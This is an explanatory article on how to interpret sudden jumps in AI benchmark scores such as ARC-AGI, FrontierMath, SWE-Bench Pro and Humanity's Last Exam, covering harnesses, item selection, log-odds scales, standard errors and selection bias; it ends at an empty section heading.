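# Interpreting sudden score jumps on new AI benchmarks

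## What is a benchmark score, and what counts as a sudden jump?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each task or question is called an item, and the score is usually the percentage of items that a system gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a new model, and forecasters and safety researchers use them to judge how fast AI is improving. The state of the art is the best score reported so far on a benchmark under stated conditions.

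Once the best models all score near the top of a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish them. Researchers call this saturation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, lists ImageNet (recognising objects in photographs) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) among the older benchmarks on which the best systems now match or exceed people. Researchers responded with much harder tests, which they expected to remain useful for years. In 2025 and 2026, the best scores on several of these rose from almost nothing to almost 100%, in one case within about six months.

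A sudden jump in a benchmark score may mean that models have become much more capable. It may also come from the software around the model, a change in the test, or something else. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how a score is produced.

### From one problem to a score

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the procedure in enough detail to follow a single problem all the way through.

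The evaluator puts standard instructions before the text of the problem to form the prompt, which is the text the model receives. Under these instructions, the model may reason at length, run Python code, and submit an answer when it is confident.

The model receives the prompt through a harness, the software that sets its prompts, tools, memory and limits during a test. Epoch AI's harness runs the Python code that the model writes and sends back whatever the code prints. Each run can last up to 30 seconds. Nothing carries over between runs, so the model must redefine its variables each time. The harness also counts tokens, the chunks of text, often shorter than a word, that a language model reads and writes. After 660,000 tokens the model must submit an answer in its next message, and the conversation ends at 1,000,000 tokens even if the model hasn't answered.

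The grader scores only a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. It runs the function and gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong or missing one. The method earns no marks, so a correct guess gets the full point, while a well-reasoned solution gets nothing if its function exceeds the 30-second limit.

The score is the average over all problems. The main part of FrontierMath, Tiers 1-3, has 295 problems. Ten are public, and Epoch AI normally reports results on the other 285, so a model that solved 268 would score 94%. Each solved problem adds about 0.35 percentage points to the score. A rise from 20% to 30% is ten percentage points.

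Other benchmarks follow the same steps with different graders. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. Its grader compares the number of actions a system needs with the median number among the people who completed the same level, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If a model does not produce a full set of outputs, the remaining tasks count as wrong, according to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

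### Who has seen the items

A test is less useful if people can find its answers, so benchmark makers split their problems into sets according to who may see them. Anyone can see a public set. Evaluators give a semi-private set only to the systems they test, and they never send a private set to an outside developer.

ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, has all three. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists 400 public training tasks, 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones. The semi-private set exists because most leading models run on their developers' computers, so an evaluator can test them only by sending the items there. Chollet and colleagues accept that this carries some risk of leakage, and describe the private set as theoretically free of it.

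To test on private items, entrants therefore hand over a complete system, which the organisers run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such entry. It used a model with openly available weights, had no internet access, and had twelve hours on four graphics processors to work through ARC-AGI-2. It scored 87.22% on the competition's "public leaderboard". The items behind that leaderboard are not public. Chollet and colleagues explain that the scores shown while a competition is running come from the semi-private tasks.

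The word "private" needs similar care, because the FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI calls private are semi-private at best by the definitions above. Epoch AI has published twelve problems and uses the rest to test commercial models, which means sending them to outside developers. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, also has exclusive access to a subset.

### What a score belongs to

People speak of "a model's score", but the number depends on several choices that the evaluator makes.

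One of them is reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at six settings. In its standard harness, the model scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at the maximum. More effort did not always raise the score, since the model scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none", about twice its result at low.

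The harness also affects the score, and on ARC-AGI-3 it raised the same model's score to 99.9%. Chollet and colleagues report an earlier case on ARC-AGI-2, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own at $0.81 per task. The company Poetiq then placed it in a harness that repeatedly revises candidate solutions using feedback on each attempt, which raised the score to 54% and the cost to $31 per task. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation, and a score can depend partly on how much money is spent on it.

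A score also depends on the version of the benchmark. Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026, so percentages from before and after that date come from different tests. Errors in the items also affect the ceiling, the highest score a sound system could reach. If the answer key is wrong for 5 items in 100, a flawless mathematician scores 95%. Other evaluators number their versions too. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a comparison by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, cites results on "CritPt v2 (hard subset)" and "AA-Omniscience v1.1".

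It also helps to know who ran the test. Stanford HAI notes that outside evaluators have sometimes measured lower scores than developers reported.

A usable score is therefore reported with the model, the reasoning effort, the harness, and the benchmark's name, version and set. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort in ARC Prize's standard harness. Without these details, two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable.

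### The recent jumps

Five benchmarks supply most of the examples of sudden jumps.

In each ARC-AGI-2 task, the system is given a few pairs of coloured grids. It must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply that rule to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. For every task, at least two human testers from the general public, with no special training, found the solution. The starting score of 3%, for OpenAI's model o3, comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), by Chollet and colleagues. The latest score, for GPT-6.2 Astra, is an ARC Prize result cited in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

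ARC-AGI-3 places an AI system in turn-based games without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of these games, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). AI models could at first solve almost none of them. Even GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

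FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems with checkable answers that would each typically take a specialist hours, or sometimes days. The 94% figure comes from Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it". The hardest 43 problems form a separate Tier 4, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that that model scored 98% on them.

In SWE-Bench Pro, the system receives a real software project and a description of a bug or missing feature, and must change the code so that a set of tests passes.

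Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many academic subjects, each with a definite answer. Stanford HAI reports that the best scores rose 30 percentage points in a single year. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a benchmark named HLE-Diamond. Scores on that benchmark cannot be treated as later scores on the original exam.

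| Benchmark | Period | Best scores | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, commercial models | May 2025 to November 2026 | 3% to 95.8% | Different models at start and end |
| ARC-AGI-2, competition entries | November 2025 to December 2026 | 24.03% to 91.25% | Private set; complete systems run offline on limited hardware |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness at the end | March to November 2026 | Under 1% to 100% | End score: GPT-6.2 Astra in a harness that uses its developer's own memory features |
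| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness at the end | March to early December 2026 | Under 1% to 81.2% | End score: Claude Fable 5.2; GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the same harness |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 to September 2026 | About 2% to 94% | Version 1 at the start; version 2 came out in June 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Eight months from its launch in September 2025 | 23.3% to 80.3% | Different models at start and end |
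| Humanity's Last Exam | One year, as given in the 2026 AI Index | Up 30 percentage points | Best models at each date |

The competition results and the latest ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that the foundation released on 4 December. "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports a slightly lower score for Claude Fable 5.2, 79% in the standard harness.

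There is no agreed threshold for calling a rise sudden, but a gain of at least half the scale within two years is a reasonable one. Every row of the table meets it except Humanity's Last Exam, where the recorded gain is smaller and covers only one year. The speeds still vary considerably. The best score rose by about four percentage points a month on FrontierMath, about five on ARC-AGI-2 (counting only commercial models), and about seven on SWE-Bench Pro. On ARC-AGI-3, it rose by more than sixteen points a month between March and September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

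These averages don't show how the top score changed between the two dates. It rises only when somebody tests a new system, so it always rises in steps. ARC-AGI-2 had such a step between the two dates. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, at 37.6%.

How sudden a rise looks depends on the scale as well. A gain of five percentage points in the middle of the range means something different from a gain of five points near the top, where it may remove most of the remaining failures. Statisticians therefore often use log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

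log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of items solved. The log-odds scale does not compress gains near 0% and 100%. Commercial models on ARC-AGI-2 gained 34.6 percentage points up to December 2025 and 58.2 points after it. The difference between these gains looks smaller in log-odds, where they are about 3.0 and 3.6.

### What can cause a jump

There are five main candidates:

- The newer model may be more able, so that it solves items which earlier models could not solve under any conditions.
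- The harness or the settings may have changed. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI described a large gain for one unchanged model in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).
- The test may have changed. Correcting a wrong answer key raises the ceiling, and removing or replacing items can make the whole set easier or harder.
- Test items, their answers or close copies of them may have entered the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The model can then score well on those items without the ability that they are supposed to test.
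- Chance may have helped. The same model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next, and a small benchmark may happen to suit one model. The standard error describes the size of this effect: it is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that endless testing would give.

Several of these can act at once. For ARC-AGI-3, the models and one of the harnesses changed between March and November 2026. For FrontierMath, the models and the problems changed between 2024 and 2026. The start and end scores alone cannot show how much each change contributed.

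The usual remedy is re-scoring, or running an older model on the new version of a benchmark or in the new harness. If the older model gains 10 percentage points from the new harness, any further gain by the new model in that harness must come from something else. Even then, the total gain may not divide cleanly between the model and the harness. A better memory system may help a weak model only a little and a strong one a lot, in which case part of the gain comes from combining the two changes rather than from either alone.

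Knowing why a score rose does not tell us what it measures. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If a model became much better at grid puzzles, with no leaked answers and no change of harness, that alone would not show that it had become better at reasoning in general.

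## Why do new benchmarks start near zero and then rise so fast?

Researchers replacing a saturated benchmark look for items that the best models fail, so initial scores are low. When Scale AI launched SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025, most top models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, an earlier test of the same kind. The two best models on the new benchmark, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 23.3% and 23.1%, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*.

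Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, found the same cycle in 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used up to August 2025. At least one of the three companies had reached 80% on 27 of them. Most of the other 25 were new, with 15 dating from 2025 and eight from 2024.

### Keeping what current models fail

Humanity's Last Exam explicitly filtered out questions that leading models could already answer. Its organisers tested each submitted question on several of these models, and a multiple-choice question passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 70,000 attempts, which left about 13,000 questions for human experts to review. The final exam has 2,500. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on it, o1 scored 8.0%, and o3-mini scored 13.4% on the questions without images. Phan and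 colleagues call these low scores "partially by design".

The scores were slightly above zero because models answer somewhat randomly. Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, and that a model has no chance of answering 800 of them correctly and a 50% chance on each of the other 200. It answers about 100 correctly, and the organisers remove those questions. Its score on the remaining 900 is 0%. If the organisers run the same model again, it will get about 50 of them right, or 5.6%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

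shash42's *What does your benchmark actually measure?* gives an extreme version. Suppose a benchmark keeps only the 30% of items that one model got wrong. If errors were independent and random, a new model of the same ability would score 70%. As shash42 points out, real errors do not behave like this, since the discarded items may simply have been easier. The launch scores on Humanity's Last Exam suggest the random part of the errors was modest there. It could account for several percentage points of the later rise, but probably not for most of a 30-point gain. Phan and colleagues themselves warn against reading small rises near zero as progress.

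A filter can also be too weak to produce a low score. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote questions that are easy for people. They kept a question if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, so one failure in twenty attempts was enough. They finished writing in late July 2026. The top five of the 18 models they then tested got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, and the weakest got 69%.

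Many benchmark authors want a low starting score because it leaves room for improvement. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) summarises advice from Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-Bench, that leading models should score between 0.1% and 10% at launch, and that a benchmark that starts at 80% is already dead. Press also suggests aiming for "-200%", meaning questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* contains similar advice, to aim well above the ability of human experts.

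According to shash42, benchmark designers should aim for a score that stays low after people have tried hard to raise it, rather than just a low score at launch. Models may fail at first for a trivial reason, such as a missing instruction in the prompt, and then improve quickly in ways that have little to do with the intended ability. A later rise is therefore informative only if the score stayed low despite those earlier efforts. The two aims are compatible, and shash42 notes that Press also recommends looking for shortcuts.

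### Why the middle of the scale is steep

Selection explains the low start. The speed of the rise depends largely on the shape of the scale, which researchers often describe with a logistic model:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Ability is a single number for the model, and difficulty is a number for the benchmark on the same scale. When the two are equal, the score is 50%. The slope, a, sets how quickly the score changes as ability moves past difficulty. The exponential function is written exp, and a(ability − difficulty) is the log-odds of success.

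The curve is S-shaped, so equal gains in ability produce very unequal gains in score. A gain of 2 log-odds from −4 to −2 raises the score from 1.8% to 11.9%, while the same gain from −1 to +1 raises it from 27% to 73%. The second gain looks like a breakthrough and the first like slow progress on a hard test, even though the improvement in ability is the same in the model.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This rise of 57 percentage points doesn't require progress to have accelerated. In log-odds, it is a gain of 2.6, from about −1.2 to 1.4. If progress had been steady on this scale, the score would have passed 37% after two months, 53% after four and 68% after six. At the same pace, it would have risen from about 2% to 23% in the eight months before the benchmark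 existed, and would need another eight months to go from 80% to 98%.

It does not rule one out either, because two scores cannot show what happened between them. The calculation also assumes both scores are accurate, although OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

### Items that depend on the same skill

How fast scores rise depends on how similar the items are. If every item requires the same skill, and models lack it, the items are all nearly equally difficult. Models then fail almost every item until they acquire the skill, and soon afterwards they pass almost all of them. Scores would rise much more gradually on a benchmark with items ranging from school exercises to research problems.

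There are signs of this on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. It found instead what it calls a "binary-like pattern": once a leading model has worked out the rules of a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Whole groups of benchmarks can fall together in the same way. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a discussion among its staff, one speaker recalls two earlier waves. Around the time of GPT-4, models mastered the easier question-answering tests, and several mathematics benchmarks fell when reasoning models arrived. (A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.)

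But shared skills don't explain every failure. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into families of four that need the same skill. A model that lacked the skill should fail most of a family. Yet among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one failed question. Different models often failed the same question, so the failures weren't purely random, but they don't look like the result of one missing skill. These were easy questions that models already do well on. A common missing skill is more plausible on a new benchmark where scores are near zero.

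### When partial success earns nothing

The grading rule can make the curve even steeper. SWE-Bench Pro, for example, gives no credit for a change that only partly works. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake spoils it, the chance of success is the chance of getting one step right raised to the 20th power, assuming that mistakes are independent and the model never corrects them.

| Success on each step | Success on a 20-step task |
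|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Most of the rise in the second column comes after a model has become quite reliable at single steps.

Kelly and colleagues measured a similar effect directly. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of questions right on a single attempt and Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2%, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, the scores fell to 92.4% and 63.0%, and the gap grew to 29.4 points. If the 16 attempts had been independent, the scores would have been about 70% and 23%. The actual scores were higher because models tend to fail the same question repeatedly, which concentrates their errors in fewer families. Assuming independence therefore exaggerates the effect, but the measured effect is still large.

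### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

For each level that a system completes, the ARC-AGI-3 grader turns its comparison with people into a number:

level score = min(1.15, (H / A)²)

A is the number of actions the system used. H is the human baseline, the median number of actions for first-time players (the higher of the two middle values if there is an even number of players). An unfinished level scores zero. The equation in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the surrounding text gives the maximum as 115%. The formula shown here is the official scorer's, as given in *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual harness for such games.

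The level scores then combine into a score for each game:

game score = min(C, sum of (level number × level score) / sum of level numbers)

Later levels count for more because the first ones are tutorials that a system may pass by luck. A system's score on a game is capped at the completed levels' share of the total weight, so a system that finishes four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The final score is the average over all games.

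Squaring penalizes inefficiency heavily. In ARC Prize's example, a system that needs 20 actions where people need 10 earns 25% for the level. The designers chose this rule because a linear one would have given 50%, which they considered too generous. The effects of the rules also multiply. A system that completes the first two of five levels with twice the human number of actions scores 5%, while one that completes all five at human efficiency scores 100%. The second system's score is 20 times as high, although it completed only two and a half times as many levels with half the actions per level.

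A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline still scores 25% on a level, and that baseline is the median player. The critic momom2 therefore overstates the case in *momom2's Shortform* by calling the result "close to a binary metric" of whether a system matches the best human. The baseline was originally the second-best player. ARC Prize changed it on 14 April 2026 and raised the maximum level score from 1.0 to 1.15, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the change raised scores by about half a percentage point, so it explains almost none of the later rise.

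Squaring alone also cannot explain the low launch scores, the best of which was 0.5%. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so a completed level earns at least about 4%. A system that scored 0.5% overall therefore completed at most about an eighth of the levels, counted by weight, which means the models were failing to finish most levels and not just using too many actions.

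### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about whether scoring rules create sudden jumps. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" of language models, which are abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On some tasks, performance stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that many of these jumps came from the choice of measure. A model can get steadily better at predicting each token of an answer while its chance of getting a long answer exactly right stays near zero and then rises sharply, as in the 20-step example. When they took arithmetic problems on which GPT-3 models had seemed to improve suddenly and scored them by how many tokens of the answer were wrong, the improvement became smooth. They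 also found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice grade.

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, answered that people often need the exact result. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use. In 2024, Du and colleagues gave a different kind of reply by tracking models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text during training. On several tasks, even under smooth measures, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved.

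Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sharp rise in a score does not prove a sharp rise in ability, but they did not show that sharp rises in ability never happen. The practical change can also be sudden even when the underlying measure improves smoothly, because a program that passes all its tests may be usable when one that fails a single test is not.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

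A single benchmark is informative only while models score in the middle of its range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining about 40 benchmarks that together cover around 200 models. The method gives each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values whose S-curves, like the one above, best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI maintains an ongoing version, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

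The benchmarks can be placed on the same scale because many models have taken more than one. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty −2, a hard one has difficulty 2, and both have a slope of 1. A model with capability 0 scores 88% on the first and 12% on the second, and from these scores the researchers can work out how far apart the two benchmarks are. If a later model scores 88% on the hard benchmark, its capability is 4. It would score 99.8% on the easy one, which is too close to 100% to distinguish it from an even better model.

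This makes it possible to look for real accelerations. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. They acknowledge that one number oversimplifies a model's abilities, and that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it generally. Selection can also distort the index, because if a benchmark excludes everything that one model solved, that model will look weaker than it is and its successor's gain will look larger than it is.

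### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI applied this approach to the question of whether progress had sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the time horizon calculated by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time (on a logarithmic scale)
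- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no external tools

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well each predicted the following months. This guards against choosing a complicated curve just because it is flexible enough to fit the earlier data.

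On the first three measures, progress sped up relative to a straight line from 2023 onward. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted the data best overall. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted the data best, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

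Epoch AI cautions that it cannot separate the possible causes of the acceleration, because developers began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at about the same time as models began to reason at length. Other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. The three measures that sped up mostly concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training, so progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much.

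### Which jumps are artefacts of the scale?

Converting the recent rises into log-odds removes much of their apparent variety.

| Benchmark | Months | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, commercial models | 18 | 93 | 6.6 | 0.37 |
| ARC-AGI-2, competition entries | 13 | 67 | 3.5 | 0.27 |
| FrontierMath | 22 | 92 | 6.6 | 0.30 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8 | 57 | 2.6 | 0.32 |
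| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness at the end | About 8 | 81 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

The first four rates are similar. This does not prove that the underlying abilities improved equally fast, because benchmarks have different slopes. An average over many months can also smooth over a sudden jump. But on these four, scores seem to leap mainly because they are passing through the steep middle of the curve. Commercial models on ARC-AGI-2 gained about 0.4 log-odds a month up to December 2025 and 0.3 after it, so progress on this scale slowed slightly when the score was gaining the most points.

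Steady progress can still be fast. Three of these four series begin after reasoning models appeared. If Epoch AI is right, they show the steeper trend that followed a real break in ability in late 2024, before most of these benchmarks existed.

ARC-AGI-3 is the exception, with a rate more than twice that of the others. The rate would still be about 0.7 if the starting score had been 1% instead of 0.5%. The conversion is rough because the benchmark's score is not a simple share of items solved. Squaring also steepens the rise, and changes in the harness may have contributed. Even so, the launch models could not finish most levels, whereas GPT-6 Astra, in the harness adapted to it, beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do. Of the recent jumps, this one is the strongest candidate for a second break in ability,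 but Epoch AI's study cannot confirm it because the study ended five months before GPT-6 Astra's result.

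## Is the jump larger than chance, and is the benchmark near its ceiling?

Chance explains almost none of the headline jumps, though it can account for many of the smaller gains and new records along the way. How far a score can move by chance depends mainly on the number of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions, so the score is an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. If a model solves a share s of n independent items, the standard error of its score is:

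SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. Over many repeated tests, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true score. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores, A and B, is √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

These intervals are wide on a small test. Two of the 43 problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* are public, which leaves 41 for testing. A model that solves 30 of them scores 73%, with a standard error of 6.9 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore roughly 60% to 87%.

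Suppose one model solves 36 of the 41 problems and another solves 40, which would match the 98% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. The gap is 9.8 points, with a standard error of 5.6. If the runs are independent, a gap has to exceed about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this one is not significant.

The headline jumps are far larger than their standard errors. The 57-point rise on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The 93-point rise on ARC-AGI-2, with a set of 120 tasks, has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Even if the true errors were three times as large, chance could not produce gains of this size.

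The usual formula is unreliable for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. For 40 problems correct out of 41, it gives an interval of 93% to 102%, and for 41 out of 41 it gives a margin of error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that the formula's intervals are usually too narrow. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0% and 100%. For 40 out of 41, the Wilson interval is 87% to 99.6%.

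### Comparing two models item by item

Two models that take the same test tend to find the same items hard. Their scores therefore rise and fall together when the selection of items changes, and much of the error cancels out in the difference between them. Miller gives the standard error for such a paired comparison:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results on individual items. If both models' scores have the same standard error and r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 29% smaller than in the unpaired calculation.

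The totals alone don't show this. Suppose an older model solves 30 Tier 4 problems and a newer one solves 36. If we treat the scores as independent, they differ by only 1.7 standard errors. The sign test, a simple paired method, excludes the problems that both models solve or both miss, and gives the probability that a fair coin would split the rest at least as unevenly.

| Problems that only the newer model solves | Problems that only the older model solves | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
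|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 11 | 5 | 21% |

The score gain is the same in both rows, but only the first is significant at the 5% level. A gain of six problems is the smallest that can be significant, because gaining five and losing none has a 6% probability of happening by chance. The step from 36 to 40 therefore cannot pass this test, even if the better model solves every problem the other one does.

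Evaluators often publish only total scores, so readers cannot run a proper paired comparison. Wang (2025) offers a rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By this rule, a gap of about 3.5 points would be significant for two models that score around 80% on 500 items, whereas the unpaired formula requires about 5.

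### Repeated runs and related items

Averaging several runs reduces the error from variation in a model's answers, but not the error from the choice of items. Someone who cares only about the problems in the benchmark, such as a list of famous open questions, can ignore the second error. Most people use a benchmark to judge a wider ability, so they need to account for both errors.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on an earlier version of the set, with 48 private problems. One run used the web app and the other used Epoch AI's own harness. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run, including two that it missed in the other, for a total of eight different problems. Runs with the same score can therefore differ considerably in which problems the model solves.

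With K runs per item, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is:

variance = (V_items + V_answers / K) / n

V_items measures how much the model's chance of success differs between items, and V_answers measures how much its results vary on the same item. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A second run cuts the variance by a third and four runs halve it, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. An evaluator who treats five runs on 41 problems as one run on 205 problems will therefore underestimate the error.

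Repeated runs can still help a lot in a paired comparison, because the differences between items largely cancel out. Wang compared two versions of a model during training, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The better version led by 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and by 3.5 after averaging over five successive stages of training.

Related items make a test less precise than its size suggests. A model that misreads a passage, for example, may get every question about it wrong. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for this correlation tripled the standard error. A common approximation for the effective number of independent items is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of items, m is the number from each source, and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source.

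*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much scores vary on school mathematics problems that researchers generate from templates by changing names and numbers. Scores typically varied by 2.7 points between draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, but by 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from ten templates, ten from each. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of 0.74, so the second set was as informative as about 13 independent problems, and the ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true score only about half the time.

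How much related tasks reduce a score's precision depends on the benchmark. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, but Qiu found that only about 3% of the variation in a typical system's results came from differences between projects. On ARC-AGI-3, the levels of a game share rules and a system must complete them in order, so the number of games is a better guide to precision than the number of levels.

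### Reporting the best of several results

All these formulas assume that nobody picked the score because it was high. If a model's Tier 4 score typically varies by 4 points from run to run, the best of five runs will on average be 4.7 points above the model's true average, and the best of twenty will be 7.5 points above.

A developer can select between versions of a model as well as between runs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulates this for Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. In the simulation, testing 20 private variants and keeping the best raised the expected top score by about 50 rating points. In practice, Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on such a platform before one release, according to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026). If the variants differ in quality, choosing the best one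 is a genuine improvement, but its score will still tend to be too high.

Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of trying many. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent attempts. Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tried or how similar they were, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden attempts a published lead could survive under different assumptions about similarity. They also checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model had no statistically supported lead, even before correction for selection. Adjacent models on such a long list are bound to have close scores, so this result is a reason to distrust small differences in rank, not large jumps.

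Selection affects a leaderboard even when every developer submits a single honest result. When many models have similar ability, the one in first place probably got there partly by luck, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks, re-ranking the models on each, and measuring how far the winner's score on that sample exceeded its score on the full set.

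Xu and colleagues had results for 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified, where the two leaders tied at 79.2%. They estimate that this score is 0.9 points too high and that 13 systems belong in a top group that the results can't reliably rank. The benchmark's record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Keeping the test items secret does not remove this upward bias, because it comes from chance rather than leaked answers.

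A string of doubtful records can still add up to a real improvement. The old record usually benefited from some luck too, so part of the bias cancels out when the new record is compared with it. The risk of overstating the gain is greatest when someone compares the best of many new attempts with a single run of an older model.

### Saturation and stagnation

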